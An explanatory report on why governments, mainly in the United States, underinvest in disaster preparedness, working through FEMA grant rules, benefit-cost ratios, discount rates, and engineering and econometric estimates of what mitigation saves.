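# Why governments underinvest in disaster preparedness despite high measured returns

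## What preparedness is and how its return is calculated

Disaster preparedness is public spending before a disaster to reduce the harm it will do. It includes flood walls, warning systems, evacuation plans and the training of firefighters. Relief is public spending afterwards to help victims, clear debris and rebuild. Studies by economists and engineers usually find that preparedness saves several times what it costs, but governments still spend far more on relief. Most of the research on why they do so is American.

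Mitigation is the part of preparedness that lastingly reduces damage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines it as "any sustained action" against the long-term risk to life and property. A county that buys and demolishes a house on a flood plain is doing mitigation, because the house will not be there for the next flood to damage. A travel stipend for a firefighter who attends the National Fire Academy is also preparedness, but it leaves every building as vulnerable as before. The federal payments to farmers who lost crops to bad weather in 2000 were relief. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) includes both the stipends and the crop payments in its list of federal programs, which it uses to compare spending before and after disasters. Some researchers call all spending before a disaster "prevention" and use "preparedness" only for plans and training.

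The distinction between preparedness and relief is slightly blurred because much American mitigation money becomes available only after a disaster, although its purpose is to limit the next one. Horn (2026), in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*, told a committee of Congress that a state can take a grant that followed wildfires in one county and spend it on flood mitigation in another. Healy and Malhotra count such grants as preparedness, which seems right, since the money does not help the victims of the fire.

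### Who pays in the United States

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provides most of the country's mitigation funding. Under the U.S. Code's *Hazard mitigation* section, the president may contribute up to 75% of the cost of measures that are cost-effective and substantially reduce risk. States, localities and property owners cover the rest, in cash or in donated services and materials. In FEMA's example for homeowners, the agency pays $150,000 of a $200,000 project and the owner pays $50,000, though insurance, loans or the state may help with the owner's share. According to FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Grant Program (HMGP)* page, owners cannot apply themselves, so a local community has to apply for them. FEMA requires the community to go through its state, so a family that wants to raise its house needs its local, state and federal governments to agree.

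Healy and Malhotra note that most state spending on preparedness goes to matching federal grants. Federal decisions therefore probably determine much of what states do as well.

The program in the example, the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, has historically been FEMA's largest source of mitigation money. It opens only after the president declares a disaster, and FEMA sets its size as a percentage of the federal aid for that disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026). Between 1996 and 2019, FEMA awarded $22.4 billion through this program and $1.92 billion through its main pre-disaster program, by the Congressional Research Service's count. In 2020, FEMA replaced the smaller program with a larger one, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which communities can use without waiting for a disaster.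 But most of BRIC's money comes from a set-aside equal to 6% of certain federal aid after each major disaster, so BRIC receives less money when a year has few major disasters.

The federal share has been unsettled since 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) recounts that FEMA announced the end of BRIC in April 2025, a judge ruled the termination unlawful in December, and FEMA then offered $1 billion to cover two fiscal years. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the agency offered another $400 million to reduce flooding while it shifted responsibility towards local governments.

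Losses fall on a different mix of people. Standard homeowners' policies in the United States exclude flood damage, so households either go uninsured or buy flood insurance, mostly from a federal program with about 4.6 million policies. Many of the program's premiums do not reflect the full risk, and Horn reports that it owes the Treasury $22.5 billion. A town that doesn't build a flood wall saves its share of the cost immediately, while federal taxpayers may pay for part of the damage.

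### A flood wall, worked through

Analysts compare what a project saves with what it costs by means of a benefit-cost ratio:

benefit-cost ratio = present value of expected benefits ÷ present value of costs

"Expected" means each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability. "Present value" means analysts reduce future savings by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, before adding them up. They do this because money spent on a wall today could have earned a return elsewhere. At a 3% discount rate, $100 saved a year from now counts as about $97 today.

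Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $1 million. The wall would stop a flood that does $15 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Engineers call this the 100-year flood, and FEMA's training manual *Introduction to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2019) uses it to define the base elevation on flood maps. The name is misleading, because such a flood can happen twice in a decade or not at all for two centuries.

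One per cent of $15 million is $150,000, which is what the wall saves in expectation each year. For a project that costs C today and prevents a loss L with yearly probability p over T years, at a discount rate r, the ratio is:

ratio = (p × L ÷ C) × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] ÷ r

The last part of the formula, from the square bracket on, is the present value of one dollar a year for T years. Over a 50-year life the wall comes out like this:

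| Discount rate | Present value of $1 a year for 50 years | Present value of the wall's savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50.00 | $7.5 million | 7.5 |
| 2.2% | $30.14 | $4.5 million | 4.5 |
| 3% | $25.73 | $3.9 million | 3.9 |
| 7% | $13.80 | $2.1 million | 2.1 |

The wall saves more than it costs at every discount rate in the table, but its return at 7% is little more than half its return at 3%, mainly because a higher rate shrinks the value of savings in distant years. The $150,000 the wall saves in its fiftieth year is worth about $34,000 today at 3% and about $5,000 at 7%.

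The discount rate can decide whether a project counts as cost-effective, which FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* page defines as having a ratio of 1.0 or more. FEMA used a rate of 3.1% until April 2025, when the White House budget office restored an older rate of 7%. The higher rate now applies to any mitigation project that FEMA had not awarded by April 8 of that year, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* (2025). If the town's wall had cost $2.5 million, this change alone would have lowered its ratio from 1.5 to 0.8. The best-known American estimates, in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), use a much lower rate of 2.2%.

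The other large choice is what to count as a benefit. The wall in the example saves only property. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a research body for the construction industry, also counts deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, lost business and the loss of services such as fire stations. It includes maintenance as well as construction in the costs. The value of lives saved can make up most of the benefit. Route Fifty's *More Evidence Pre-Disaster Hazard Mitigation Investments Can Pay Off* (2018) describes a flood project with an estimated return of $11 for every $1, or $456 million over a century. About $432 million of that is the value placed on the lives of people who would otherwise drown trying to drive through floodwater. The figures imply a cost of roughly $40 million, which the remaining benefits of about $24 million would not cover. This doesn't count against the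 project, since its purpose is to save lives, but it does mean that a high ratio need not produce savings in anyone's budget.

### What an official sees of it

The chance that the 100-year flood does not occur during a four-year term is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Over two terms it is 92%. Most officials who build the wall therefore leave office without seeing it work. There is about a 60% chance that the flood never occurs in the wall's 50 years, and this is already included in the ratio of 3.9.

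The town pays the $1 million construction cost upfront, while its expected savings over the first four years come to about $560,000 at a 3% discount rate. An official who counted only the current term would correctly calculate that the wall costs more than it saves, and would reject it.

Even if the flood comes, an official will find it hard to claim credit for the wall. Healy and Malhotra point out that citizens cannot observe what the disaster would have done without the spending, but someone who receives a relief payment knows what it is worth. The flood may also come years after the official who built the wall has left office.

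### Why a high average is not enough

Published ratios are nearly always averages over money already spent, while a decision to spend more depends on the marginal return, meaning the return on the next dollar. A high ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that governments spend too little.

A county might have five possible projects that cost $1 million each and would save $10 million, $6 million, $3 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million. If it builds only the best two, its average return is 8 to 1, and it should build more because the next project would return 3 to 1. If it builds the best four, its average return is still about 5 to 1, but the remaining project would lose 40 cents on the dollar. The county underinvests only in the first case, but a researcher who had only the averages would conclude that it underinvests in both.

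One published estimate resembles the second county. The National Institute of Building Sciences studied how far designers of new buildings should exceed the 2015 model building codes, for instance by raising houses higher above flood level. It added improvements step by step until the last one only just paid for itself, so spending more would not be worthwhile. Yet the institute's *Mitigation Saves* fact sheets give an average return of about $4 for every $1 on all the improvements up to that point. A country that built to exactly this standard could keep reporting a 4-to-1 return after it had run out of worthwhile improvements of this kind.

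The same caution applies to the institute's better-known average of six to one for federal mitigation grants. That average also combines quite different returns, from $6.81 per dollar in Kansas down to $3.26 in California, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants*, although the samples in some states are small. Healy and Malhotra similarly warn about their own, much higher estimate that if the government funds the most urgent projects first, the best project not yet funded will return somewhat less than the average. How much less depends on how well governments choose, and good projects may remain unfunded where politics or paperwork decides which ones go ahead.

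A government underinvests when the next dollar spent on preparedness would save more than a dollar and do more good than it would in its best alternative use. FEMA's threshold, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.0, tests only the first condition. A flood wall with a ratio of 1.3 passes even if the same money would do twice as much good in a hospital.

There is little direct evidence on the return to an additional dollar of preparedness spending, but demand for BRIC grants offers a hint. Over fiscal years 2020 to 2023, applicants requested $15.7 billion from the program, which had $4.8 billion to give, according to the Congressional Research Service. FEMA requires a benefit-cost analysis for every project seeking a mitigation grant, as RAND (2023) explains, so the unfunded applications probably included many projects whose benefits would have exceeded their costs. But applicants prepare those analyses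 themselves, and they usually expect the federal government to pay three quarters of the cost, so they have reason to apply for projects they would never fund alone. The unmet demand therefore makes underinvestment more plausible but doesn't measure it.

### The puzzle and its possible explanations

Federal relief spending was more than fifteen times federal preparedness spending between 1985 and 2004, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures. This is odd if the measured returns are even roughly right and additional preparedness spending would still earn a fair part of them.

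Governments may underinvest because voters reward incumbents for relief and ignore preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra concluded from presidential elections. Officials may also be acting on a belief about voters that is outdated or was never true. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, and disputes that belief. The people who decide whether to prepare may not bear the full loss if they don't, because federal aid and underpriced insurance cover part of it. Budget rules may withhold money until a disaster has happened, as they do for FEMA's largest mitigation program. Or the studies may overstate how much the next dollar would save, in which case governments are underinvesting by less than the average returns suggest.

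## Engineering estimates of what mitigation saves

The best-known estimates of what mitigation saves are engineers' forecasts of future damage. In 2005 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that FEMA's mitigation grants return $4 for every $1 spent. Mechler (2016), in *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management*, reports that this estimate covers more than 5,400 projects, which cost $3.5 billion and would save $14 billion. According to the supplement to Mechler's review, FEMA commissioned the study at the Senate's request, and a team of more than 30 experts carried it out.

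Between 2017 and 2019 the institute extended the work to more grant programs and to other kinds of mitigation, such as building codes. Its average for federal grants rose to 6 to 1. The increase doesn't show that the grants got better, because the institute had also added programs and revised its analysis. These are the dollars saved per dollar spent in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Every American Faces Natural Hazards, and the Risk Is Growing* (2019), with a dash where it gives no estimate:

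| Hazard | Federal grants | Adopting modern codes | Exceeding codes | Retrofitting private buildings | Retrofitting utilities and transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Hurricane surge | – | – | 7 | – | – |
| Wind | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Earthquake | 3 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Fire where houses meet wild land | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – |
| All hazards | 6 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

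The columns start from different baselines, so the 11 to 1 ratio for codes doesn't mean that codes are a better buy than grants. That ratio compares buildings that meet the latest codes with buildings that meet the standards of about 1990, and the improvements add only about 1% to construction costs. A state that has kept its code up to date already has most of this gain. The ratio for exceeding codes starts from the 2015 model codes and is lower, averaging 4 to 1.

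The column on private buildings is the most relevant to underinvestment because it covers money that nobody has spent yet. The institute estimates that the country could efficiently spend about $520 billion on 15 kinds of improvement to existing homes and save about $2.2 trillion. Federal mitigation grants, by comparison, totaled $27 billion over 23 years. If the estimates are roughly right, many worthwhile projects remain undone, though some would return much less than others. Fire retrofits return only 2 to 1, while retrofits against every other hazard return at least 6 to 1. Because the overall average is 4 to 1, a large part of the $520 billion would go to fire retrofits.

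### How the institute arrives at a ratio

For the federal grants, the institute began with a representative sample of projects that FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Economic Development Administration had funded between 1993 and 2016. The flood projects involved buying and demolishing buildings on flood plains, mostly houses. Communities also added shutters and safe rooms to protect against wind, strengthened buildings against earthquakes, and replaced roofs and cleared vegetation to protect houses from wildfire.

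Each project's savings depend on disasters that have not happened yet. Mechler describes how analysts usually estimate these savings. They estimate how much damage a site would suffer without the project in events of different yearly probability, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve is the expected damage per year. They then draw a second curve for the same site with the project in place. The area between the two curves is the project's yearly benefit.

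Suppose a riverside house would suffer $40,000 of damage in a 10-year flood, $100,000 in a 50-year flood, and $160,000 in a 100-year flood or anything rarer. Smaller floods don't reach it. If damage rises steadily between these points, the expected loss is about $8,500 a year:

| Floods | Yearly probability | Average damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 10-year and 50-year flood | 8% | $70,000 | $5,600 |
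| Between the 50-year and 100-year flood | 1% | $130,000 | $1,300 |
| Rarer than the 100-year flood | 1% | $160,000 | $1,600 |

If the town buys the house and demolishes it, it saves the full $8,500 a year. If it raises the house above the level of the 100-year flood, the rarest floods might still do $60,000 of damage, or an expected $600 a year, so the project saves $7,900 a year. Over 50 years at a 2.2% discount rate, demolition saves about $256,000 and raising the house saves about $238,000. If the purchase cost $200,000 and raising the house cost $80,000, the benefit-cost ratios would be 1.3 and 3.0.

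Two thirds of the expected loss comes from the most frequent floods, although rare floods are far more destructive. This helps explain why flood projects tend to show higher returns than earthquake projects. A wall or buyout near a river that floods every decade or two has many chances to recover its cost, while a braced building may stand for a century without a serious earthquake.

The National Institute of Building Sciences then assigns a monetary value to deaths, injuries and the other losses that the curves leave out. For safe rooms, it must also consider who could reach the room in time. A hospital shelter, for example, can protect people at any hour of the year. The institute reports an average benefit-cost ratio of 4.25 to 1 for safe rooms in private homes and 8 to 1 for school gyms and cafeterias that double as shelters. The school ratio is higher because the community pays only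 the extra cost of hardening a building it wanted anyway.

The last step, which the headline totals do not show, is extrapolation from a sample of projects. The sampled flood projects had an average benefit-cost ratio of about 7, and the institute applied that average to all $11.5 billion of federal flood grants to conclude that they will eventually save $82 billion. The estimate for fire is based on 25 grants.

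The sample also leaves out everything federal agencies build or run themselves, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' levees, weather warnings and the Forest Service's prescribed burns. The six-to-one ratio therefore measures the return on one fairly narrow kind of preparedness. Advocates have often ignored such limits. According to Retrofit Magazine, advocates used the 2005 ratio to justify all types of mitigation, despite guidance that it applied only to the kinds FEMA had funded.

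### What makes up the six dollars

The largest single benefit of the grants is the prevention of deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, which the institute values at $68 billion out of $158 billion. Property comes next, at $58 billion. But this mixture hides two very different kinds of project, as becomes clear when the institute's figures for flood grants are set beside what remains of the totals:

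| Benefit, in billions of dollars | Flood grants | Wind, earthquake and fire grants |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 53 | 5 |
| Living expenses and direct business losses | 10 | 3 |
| Insurance | 9 | 2 |
| Indirect business losses | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of services | 0 | 2 |
| Deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress | 5 | 63 |
| **Total benefit** | **82** | **76** |
| **Cost** | **11.5** | **15.9** |

Without the value the institute placed on human life and health, flood grants would still return almost 7 to 1, while the other grants would return about 0.8 to 1. Most of those other grants paid for wind protection, and the benefit-cost ratio of a tornado shelter depends almost entirely on the value an analyst assigns to an avoided injury.

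Injuries account for much more of the institute's $68 billion than deaths do. That figure covers about 600 deaths, 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress and a million nonfatal injuries prevented. At $10 million per life, the deaths would account for only $6 billion, leaving an average of roughly $60,000 for each injury. Halving the value of injuries would lower the overall return on federal grants from 5.8 to about 4.6.

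Earthquake projects show the same dependence on a smaller scale. The institute found that they save less in property than they cost, and are worthwhile only when avoided casualties are counted too. Mechler describes a similar result from Istanbul, where Smyth and colleagues studied the bracing of an apartment building. Without a value for lives saved, bracing lost money over every period they tried, up to 50 years. When they valued each life at $400,000, it paid for itself over any period longer than ten years.

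Of the estimated $6 saved per $1 spent on mitigation, 43% is the value of avoided deaths and injuries, although Pew Charitable Trusts describes the $6 as a saving "in post disaster recovery costs". Much of the property saving goes to homeowners and insurers. The government saves money only where it would otherwise have paid for repairs, aid or medical care. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a government that spends $1 billion on mitigation should not expect its relief spending to fall by $6 billion.

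The institute estimates that developers, owners, lenders, tenants and the wider community would all see a net gain if one year's new buildings exceeded the codes, which would add $3.6 billion to construction costs. The gain for developers is puzzling, because they could build sturdier houses without waiting for a law. Perhaps they don't know about the gain, or buyers won't pay extra for safety they cannot see. The model may also count money that developers would not receive.

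### Why Kansas scores higher than California

Grants save nearly $7 per dollar in Kansas and just over $3 in California, probably mostly because the two states face different hazards, rather than because Kansas chooses better projects. Pew's national figures are $6.55 for flood grants, $5.57 for wind, $3.22 for fire and $2.79 for earthquakes. No state's flood grants return less than $6.30, so much of California's money must have gone to other hazards, presumably earthquakes and fire. Kansas's overall return is higher than any state's return on flood grants alone, so its wind projects must return even more.

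Returns for a single hazard differ much less between states. Flood returns range only from $6.30 in Nevada to $6.70 in Arizona, and earthquake returns from $2 in Indiana to $3 in Montana. Wind is the exception, with returns of $3.67 in Massachusetts and $7.33 in New Hampshire. Some states have few sampled projects, so these differences are a poor guide to which state governments spend well.

### The discount rate and FEMA's own test

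The institute's discount rate of 2.2%, which it describes as the cost of borrowing, is far below the 7% that FEMA must now use. The effect of that difference is easy to approximate if the benefits of each project arrive evenly over 50 years:

| Federal grants | At 2.2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Wind | 5.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Fire | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Earthquake | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
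| All | 5.8 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

The benefit-cost ratio would actually fall more for demolished houses, because removing them prevents damage for longer than 50 years, and less for shutters that wear out sooner. Either way, the average grant still saves more than it costs at 7%. The higher rate weakens the case for earthquake projects more, since with an average ratio of 1.3, many individual projects could lose money.

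When FEMA cut its discount rate from 7% to 3.1% in May 2024, it said the change would make it easier for communities to show that their projects were cost-effective.

Another objection is that the FEMA part of the institute's sample excludes the worst proposals, which fell below FEMA's benefit-cost threshold of 1.0. This does not bias an estimate of what past grants achieved, since that money went only to projects that had passed. But it is a mistake to apply the six-to-one ratio to a proposal that has not yet been tested against the threshold.

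Before 2024, FEMA also applied its test at a 7% discount rate, which was higher than the institute's. A 50-year project that barely passed, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.0, would have a ratio of 2.2 at the institute's rate. Even the weakest grant FEMA could properly approve would therefore have looked like a good investment in the institute's results.

Defenders of the figures can reply that new grants would have to pass the same test. If FEMA received more money and kept its rules, it would still fund only projects that return at least 1 to 1 at a 7% discount rate, or about 2 to 1 by the institute's method. If it had already funded the best projects, the next ones would return less than the average of 6 to 1. Provided that applicants don't exaggerate, a reasonable guess for additional grants is therefore between 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, a wide range that lies entirely above the break-even point.

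### Who paid for the studies

HUD funded the 2019 edition of the study. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the sponsors of earlier editions included FEMA, the Economic Development Administration, the International Code Council, the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, the American Institute of Architects and the National Fire Protection Association.

Several of the study's funders had a stake in its results. FEMA, HUD and the Economic Development Administration had awarded the grants it evaluated. The International Code Council publishes the model building codes for which the study found a benefit-cost ratio of 11 to 1. To estimate the value of exceeding those codes for wind, the institute used the insurers' own standard, FORTIFIED.

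There is no sign that the sponsors dictated results, and the institute published some unwelcome ones, such as the finding that earthquake grants do not prevent enough property damage to cover their cost. If the sponsors had any influence, it would more likely be on defensible choices of method that raise the estimated return. The obvious candidate is the 2.2% discount rate, which gives more than twice the return that a 7% rate would.

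### Estimates from other countries

Mechler collected 52 analyses from the international literature on projects against floods, storms, earthquakes, droughts and landslides, and kept the 39 that accounted for how likely the disaster was. The average ratio of benefits to costs was 3.7. Flood projects averaged 4.6, earthquake projects 3.0 and wind projects 2.6, though there were only eight analyses for earthquakes and seven for wind. Individual estimates ranged from less than 0.1 to 50.

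Mechler dropped the other 13 analyses because they treated the disaster as certain. An analyst who does this credits a project with the whole loss it would prevent, however unlikely that loss is. Mechler thinks this error tends to inflate very high published returns, such as 100 to 1 or even 1,000 to 1. Shreve and Kelman's earlier review, *Does mitigation save?* (2014), found solid evidence that reducing disaster risk pays. It criticised the studies for rarely testing their assumptions and for ignoring the harm that projects can do, but Mechler says it did not consider the role of probability.

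Mechler's average agrees with the institute's 2005 ratio of 4 to 1, but the two figures are not independent, because Mechler's summary draws partly on the institute's study. Discount rates also differ. Development banks commonly use 10%, at which $1 a year for 50 years is worth about $10 today, compared with $30 at the institute's 2.2%. The same project could therefore have a benefit-cost ratio of 3 at a development bank's rate and 9 at the institute's.

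Some of the most useful evidence in Mechler's review comes from projects with disappointing returns, such as the embankments along the Rohini river in northern India. Using a 10% discount rate, the official costs and the engineers' assumptions, Kull and colleagues calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 4.6. The ratio fell as they made the inputs more realistic. It roughly halved when they included the actual cost of the land, then dropped to 1.6 when they accounted for poor maintenance, which sometimes caused the embankments to fail. It reached 1.0 when they also included the damage to fields and health from water trapped behind the embankments.

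Mechler also compares two studies of wind-proofing houses on the Caribbean island of St Lucia. One estimated a return of 20 to 25 cents per dollar across the island. The other looked at houses in specific locations and found returns of up to $2.70 per dollar. Both could be right, because the same shutters are worth much more on an exposed hillside than in a sheltered valley. If so, a government would lose money by wind-proofing every house but could still gain by wind-proofing the most exposed ones.

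Even a correct benefit-cost ratio doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is. For an earthquake program in Colombia, Ghesquiere and colleagues estimated a 32% chance that benefits would exceed costs and a 10% chance that they would be ten times as large. Much of the value of such a program comes from a few disastrous scenarios, and in most others a critic will be able to point out that the money achieved nothing.

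Most of this evidence concerns walls, embankments and stronger buildings, because their benefits are the easiest to count. Non-structural measures, such as training, warnings and planning, may be more cost-efficient on average. That is the conclusion of *Cost-benefit analysis of disaster risk reduction*, a synthesis commissioned by the German relief alliance Aktion Deutschland Hilft. But the evidence for non-structural measures is weaker. *Enhancing efficiency in humanitarian action through reducing risk*, which assessed 157 case studies, lists low methodological quality among the obstacles to general conclusions. None of the three studies of broad community programs in Mechler's review accounted properly for probability.

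### The Chamber of Commerce's 13 to 1

The highest of the recent headline figures comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the insurer Allstate, which announced in June 2024 that every $1 spent on preparedness saves $13. They modelled 25 disasters that each cause between $1 billion and $130 billion in damage and cleanup costs, according to the Chamber's *New report finds investing in resilience saves jobs and incomes* (2024). *Preparation Pays Off*, an article on the insurance comparison site Insurify, divides the $13 into $6 of cleanup costs and $7 of economic costs.

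The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's sequel, *Beyond the Payoff* (2025), gives larger figures. It estimates that each dollar not invested today costs an average of $22.60 in future economic activity, and up to $33 in the worst case. Every scenario assumes that the disaster strikes in 2035.

Mechler warned against making that assumption. The town's $1 million flood wall has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.9 over its whole life, at a 3% discount rate. An analyst who assumes that the $15 million flood will come in 2035 would instead get a ratio of 15 before discounting, even though the chance of such a flood within ten years is a little under 10%.

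The Chamber's hurricane scenario can be broken down in the same way. Communities spend $8.3 billion over ten years, which halves the damage from a $100 billion storm. The $50 billion saved, plus about $10.8 billion of avoided lost output, comes to $60.8 billion. That is roughly 7.3 times the investment, in line with the Chamber's reported ratio of 7.30. So more than four fifths of what the Chamber calls lost "economic activity" in this scenario is physical damage. Adding the two together may also count some losses twice, since a factory's value already reflects what it would have produced. For this reason, Mechler cautions that effects on national output cannot simply be added to other losses.

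If the spending only reduced damage from that storm, it would break even at about a 14% chance of the storm hitting within the decade. A region with a long coastline might well face that risk, but a single city probably would not. Stronger buildings would also reduce damage from smaller storms and would still be standing after 2035, but the Chamber's ratio leaves out both benefits.

The tornado scenario is harder to defend. A tornado that does $1 billion of damage is very unlikely to hit a given town in a given decade. The figures are also odd. Cutting preparedness spending by $1 million over ten years raises the loss of local output by $360 million, from $1.87 billion to $2.23 billion, while spending an extra $102 million lowers it by $930 million. Nothing about roofs and shelters explains why the last $1 million would save so much more per dollar than the next $102 million.

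The Chamber's 13 to 1 ratio and the institute's 6 to 1 ratio are therefore not directly comparable. The institute weights each loss by its probability and includes deaths and injuries, which make up its largest category of benefit. The Chamber counts damage, cleanup and lost output from disasters that it assumes will happen. Its figures may be useful to a mayor who wants to know how badly a hurricane would hurt local jobs, but the institute's lower ratio is a much better guide to whether the next dollar of preparedness is worth spending.

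Even the institute's figures are forecasts, which can be wrong about how often a river floods or how well a town will maintain its wall. For the Rohini embankments, the benefit-cost ratio was 4.6 under the engineers' assumptions but 1.0 based on the embankments' record. Healy and Malhotra used damage from past disasters in American counties instead of engineering models, and estimated a return of about 15 to 1.

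## Estimates from actual disaster losses

Researchers can also use damage that has already occurred, rather than forecasts, to test whether places that received more preparedness money lost less. Actual losses reflect any bad design or neglect, so this method doesn't depend on an engineer's prediction of how a wall will perform. But researchers can't observe what a county would have lost without the money, so they have to infer it from other counties and other years.

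Healy and Malhotra estimated how preparedness spending affected actual disaster losses in almost every American county. For the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, they related property and crop damage in the three years before the vote to federal preparedness spending in the two previous election cycles. They compared each county with its own average to remove the effect of permanent differences, such as having a coastline, and adjusted for years when damage was high nationwide.

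### From an elasticity to 15 to 1

Their main result is an elasticity of −0.105, which means that 1% more preparedness spending went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. The saving per dollar in one cycle is therefore:

(0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

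A flood wall still works after four years, so Healy and Malhotra add the savings from later cycles. They assume 4% interest a year, which compounds to 17% over four years, and 6% depreciation, which compounds to 26%. Each cycle's saving is then worth 1 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26), or about 68%, of the one before:

$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …) ≈ $15

About $8.40 of the $15 comes from the first two cycles. The regression looks back only two cycles, so the rest, nearly half, comes from savings that Healy and Malhotra assume will continue.

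The estimate is also imprecise. The elasticity has a standard error of 0.042, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.19. This implies savings of $1.60 to $13 per dollar in one cycle, or roughly $3 to $27 in total. Even the low end would make preparedness a good investment, but the interval reflects only statistical noise, not possible errors in the spending figures.

The estimated return depends heavily on the spending figures. Damage was about 70 times preparedness spending, so even a small elasticity produces a large return. If the list of federal programs missed half of the money, the true return would be about half as large. Healy and Malhotra's total averages $195 million a year between 1985 and 2004. Davlasheridze (2013), in *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses*, counts more than $13 billion of FEMA mitigation grants since 1989,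 or over $500 million a year. The large grants after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 must explain some of the gap, but it's not clear that they explain all of it.

The way spending was measured may also have raised the estimate. Most counties received no preparedness money in a given cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added $1 to each county's spending per person before taking logarithms. Average spending was about $2.40 per person over two cycles. For a county at that average, 1% more spending raises the total, including the added $1, by 0.7%. Adjusting for this would lower the estimate from $7.37 to around $5.

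Money for training and other help with disaster response had no measurable effect on later damage. This is not surprising, since a well-trained fire crew mainly saves lives, which the damage figures leave out. Relief had no statistically significant effect either. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but relief budgets were more than fifteen times larger, and even taken at face value, the estimate implies a saving of less than 20 cents per dollar of relief in a cycle.

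To illustrate what voters lose, Healy and Malhotra suppose that the government spends another $1 per person on preparedness, or about $291 million in total. If each dollar returns $15, the net gain would be $4.07 billion. They expect a gain in the billions even if the additional projects return less than the average.

### Money follows disasters

The most serious threat to the estimate is that mitigation grants tend to go to places that a disaster has just hit. A county that suffers a once-in-a-century flood receives grants and then, most likely, has a few ordinary years. In a simple comparison, the grants would appear to have caused the fall in damage even if they had no effect.

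Healy and Malhotra address this by controlling for earlier damage and relief. Damage does fall back strongly towards normal: 1% more damage in the previous two cycles was associated with 0.47% less in the next. The controls lower the preparedness elasticity from 0.134 to 0.106, and the total return from nearly $20 to about $15. They may not remove the whole problem, because each county contributes only three observations and one hurricane can account for most of the damage in its record. Counties that win grants may also have more capable officials, or may be tightening their building rules at the same time, and the estimated effect of the grants would include the effects of these differences.

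The loss records are also rough. If a disaster does $1 million of damage across ten counties, the national database may list $100,000 for each. Healy and Malhotra divided such losses by population and got similar results, but neither method shows how much damage each county actually suffered. Petkov (2021), in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation*, raises the same problem with losses that the weather service reports for zones covering several counties. This flaw probably hides some of the savings from preparedness, because some of the damage in poorly protected counties is recorded under well-protected neighbors.

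### Smaller returns in later studies

Later studies also find that preparedness reduces damage, but most estimate lower returns. *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) estimates that spending 1% more on risk reduction and warnings lowers hurricane damage by 0.21%, compared with 0.12% for the same increase in recovery and clean-up spending. It also estimates that the marginal return on long-term mitigation is almost twice the return on recovery spending.

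Their result for recovery spending differs from Healy and Malhotra's finding on relief. This may be because Healy and Malhotra count payments to farmers for lost crops as relief, and those payments don't protect buildings. FEMA's recovery money pays for debris removal and repairs, which could plausibly reduce damage in the next storm.

Mitigation money tends to go to places that have had disasters, and Petkov tried to account for this by comparing counties that faced similar risks. The study covers 904 coastal counties between 2000 and 2020. Petkov trained an algorithm to predict each county's losses from 70 variables, such as past disasters and the share of buildings near water. He then grouped counties with similar predicted losses, incomes and populations, and compared those that spent heavily on mitigation with those that didn't. The loss data come from aid applications, disaster loans,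 public repair costs and federal flood insurance claims. These records identify the county but leave out most of what private insurers pay for wind damage.

The top 5% of counties by mitigation spending spent an average of 0.55% of their yearly output on it, and their losses over the next five years were lower by 0.62% of output. Each dollar spent therefore saved $1.13 over five years, and the saving reaches almost $3 over 20 years. Petkov measures what counties gained by spending more than similar counties, so this estimate is closer to a marginal return than the engineers' averages are. The savings per dollar shrink as spending rises.

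| Study | Damage covered | Saved per $1 | How the savings are counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | All natural disasters | $7.37 | One election cycle |
| Healy and Malhotra | All natural disasters | About $15 | All future cycles, partly assumed |
| Davlasheridze and colleagues | Hurricanes | $1.15 | One year's losses against all earlier spending |
| Petkov | Hurricanes, floods and severe storms | $1.13 | Five years |
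| Petkov | Hurricanes, floods and severe storms | Almost $3 | 20 years |

The $1.15 figure is Petkov's restatement of the hurricane study's result, and it may understate the lifetime return because it counts only one year's losses. Petkov similarly restates the result of a 2021 flood study by Davlasheridze and Miao as $1.80 per dollar.

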